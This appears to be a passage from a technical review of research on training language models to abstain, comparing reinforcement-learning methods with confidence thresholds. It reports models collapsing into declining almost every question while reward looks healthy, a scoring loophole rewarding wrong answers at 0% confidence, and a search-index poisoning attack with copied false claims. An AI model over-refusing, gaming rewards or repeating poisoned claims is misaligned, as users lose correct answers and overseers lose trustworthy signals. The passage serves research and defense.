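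TruthRL makes a model answer differently as well as abstain, so a lower error rate doesn't show that it has learned when to abstain. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects. Let a be the share of questions answered and e the error rate before any abstention. Then

risk = e/a − G − D × (1 − a)/a,

where D is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. G is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the right ones it spoiled, as a share of the answers given.

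For example, suppose a model would get 400 of 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all, and the system withholds 300 answers. If D is 84%, 252 of those 300 would have been wrong, which leaves 148 errors among the 700 answers given, a risk of 21.1%. If training also corrects a net 35 of the 700 (G = 5%), 113 errors remain and the risk is 16.1%.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B with TruthRL, then set a threshold on each original model so that it answered the same share of questions as its trained version. With agreement as the signal, 84.6% of the answers withheld by the threshold were wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL, so TruthRL was no better at choosing what to withhold. Its risk was still lower (26.9% against 31.3%) because it answered better, with G averaging 5.1%.

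This suggested training for accuracy alone and using a threshold to decide when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues call the combination TAPS, short for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They compared it with TruthRL, with a version of "I don't know" fine-tuning called R-Tuning, and with UCPO, a newer reinforcement learning method. Each row of the table compares average risk, in percent, at the coverage of the method in the first column. Both threshold columns use the probe.

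| Trained method | Its risk | Threshold on original model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

Two of the three trained methods did worse than even a threshold on the untrained model. The researchers also tried TruthRL with two other rewards for abstaining, −0.5 and +0.5. Across all three versions of TruthRL, TAPS had 1.5 points lower risk on average and won 17 of 27 comparisons.

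That average combines one model on which TAPS seems clearly better and two on which it seems about equal. On Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three built to reason at length, TAPS won all nine comparisons and its risk was about 5 points lower. On the other two, it won 8 of 18 and its risk was 0.3 points higher. The 27 comparisons also aren't independent, since they cover the same nine pairs of model and question set three times.

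Even if the two methods perform equally well, the threshold is preferable because the builder can adjust it. Changing how often a trained model answers requires retraining, which may not work. Adding a threshold to TruthRL can only withhold more answers, because the model gives none for the questions it has already declined.

Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama. Refitting the probe after training largely avoided this, so builders should refit the signal and choose the cut-off again whenever the model changes.

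All of these questions were factual, and the models answered them without search. The comparison is a good reason to try a threshold first, but nobody has shown that the same result holds when an assistant has to judge whether a page about leave covers contractors.

### When training makes a model stop answering

Changing the reward for abstaining gave surprisingly little control over how often TruthRL answered. When Zhang and colleagues scored abstentions at −1, the same as wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly every question. Raising the reward for abstaining to −0.9 sharply reduced the share of questions it answered, and raising it further, up to 0, made little difference.

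Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied a more extreme collapse, in which a model almost entirely stops answering. If p is the chance that the model answers, training pushes p with a strength proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.001. Training normally includes a second force that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but the same factor weakens that force too. A model that has almost stopped answering can therefore take a very long time to recover.

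The proof requires three conditions: answering every training question loses points on average, abstaining is an action the model chooses during training, and the model judges easy and hard questions through the same limited signal. The penalties on hard questions then also discourage the model from answering easy ones.

In the experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 94–97% of a group of 500 questions correctly when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median chance of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 100%. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the chance of answering fell just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

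The average reward rises towards zero during such a collapse, because a model that declines everything loses no points. Someone watching only the reward would think training was going well, so it's important to track how often the model still answers questions it is known to get right.

Many training systems divide each group's scores by their standard deviation, which can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Take a group of eight responses with two abstentions, which earn 0, and six wrong answers, which earn −c. The mean is −0.75c and the standard deviation is 0.433c. Each abstention is 0.75c above the mean, so it scores 0.75c/0.433c = 1.73 after the division. Because c cancels out, the model learns the same thing from this group whether c is 1 or 9.

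Che and colleagues recommend keeping abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and software applies the cut-off afterwards. The training reward combines a Brier score for the reported confidence with a larger reward for a correct answer. With the Brier score alone, a model that is right 30% of the time would get 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79 on average by reporting its confidence honestly, but could get 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting 0%. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

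TruthRL may have avoided the full collapse because it uses c = 1, where erasing the penalty changes nothing. Questions with retrieved passages may also be easy enough that answering them all doesn't lose points.

### Training search agents to abstain

Ordinary reinforcement learning for search agents rewards only right answers, which can remove whatever caution the model had. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and then tested it on questions after deleting every passage that held the answer. Within 100 training steps, its abstention rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%. Even the original 47% didn't reflect good judgement, because all the models they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was there.

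Rewarding abstention can easily make a model abstain too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen2.5-7B agent 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. To maximize its expected score, the agent should have abstained only when its chance of being right was under 5%. But it abstained on 99.9% of questions, because abstaining is much easier to learn than searching in several steps.

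Fine-tuning the agent first on 5,000 example searches prevented this. The researchers then compared fixed rewards for abstaining with an adaptive reward, which is larger for questions the model usually gets wrong. The table gives average results per hundred questions on three question sets that require combining facts.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with c = 1 | Score with c = 9 |
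|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 | 12 | −337 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 | 22 | −197 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6 | 13.3 | 44.1 | 29 | −77 |
| Adaptive | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 | 25 | −198 |

The adaptive reward kept four more right answers than the fixed reward of 0.2 and about as many wrong ones. It ranks first on the paper's measure, which balances accuracy against the share of given answers that are right. But under the scoring rule used here, the fixed reward of 0.8 did better at both penalties. A more cautious setting of the adaptive reward scored 30 at c = 1 and −97 at c = 9.

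The adaptive reward limits how cautious an agent can become. The reward for abstaining is 1 − p^γ, where p is the model's estimated chance of being right and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. With the recommended γ of 0.2, answering has the higher expected reward whenever p is above about 25%, and even the most cautious setting raises that threshold only to 50%. A further adjustment during training shifts these figures somewhat. A builder with c = 9 needs a threshold of 90%. The study didn't compare training the agents with using a confidence threshold, so it doesn't show whether the training was worth the effort.

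An abstention can also be a useful signal inside the system. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), one part of the system searches and another writes the answer or abstains. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers forced answers to questions on which the writer had abstained, so the abstentions were informative. The researchers suggest that an abstention could trigger another search before the system declines to answer.

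A threshold or a reward for abstaining won't help much if the agent never finds the right page and is sure of the wrong one. Yang, Zeng and Li added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the search collection, leaving the true source in place. This overturned 58–73% of the answers that agents had got right. Three agents examined more closely repeated the false claim 25–34% of the time when they still found the true source, and 70–85% of the time when they missed it. The copies filled the top results, and the agents stopped searching early.

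EchoSpec trains agents on altered versions of the document collection. Some contain copied claims, and some have the evidence deleted, in which case the agent should abstain. It also gives agents a bonus for finding the original source, whatever they then answer. This training cut the share of overturned answers to about 30%, although the agents still reached the original source only about a quarter of the time. An outdated leave rule repeated in eight old newsletters could mislead a benefits agent just as copied claims do, and deleting the newsletters from the index would take less work than training.
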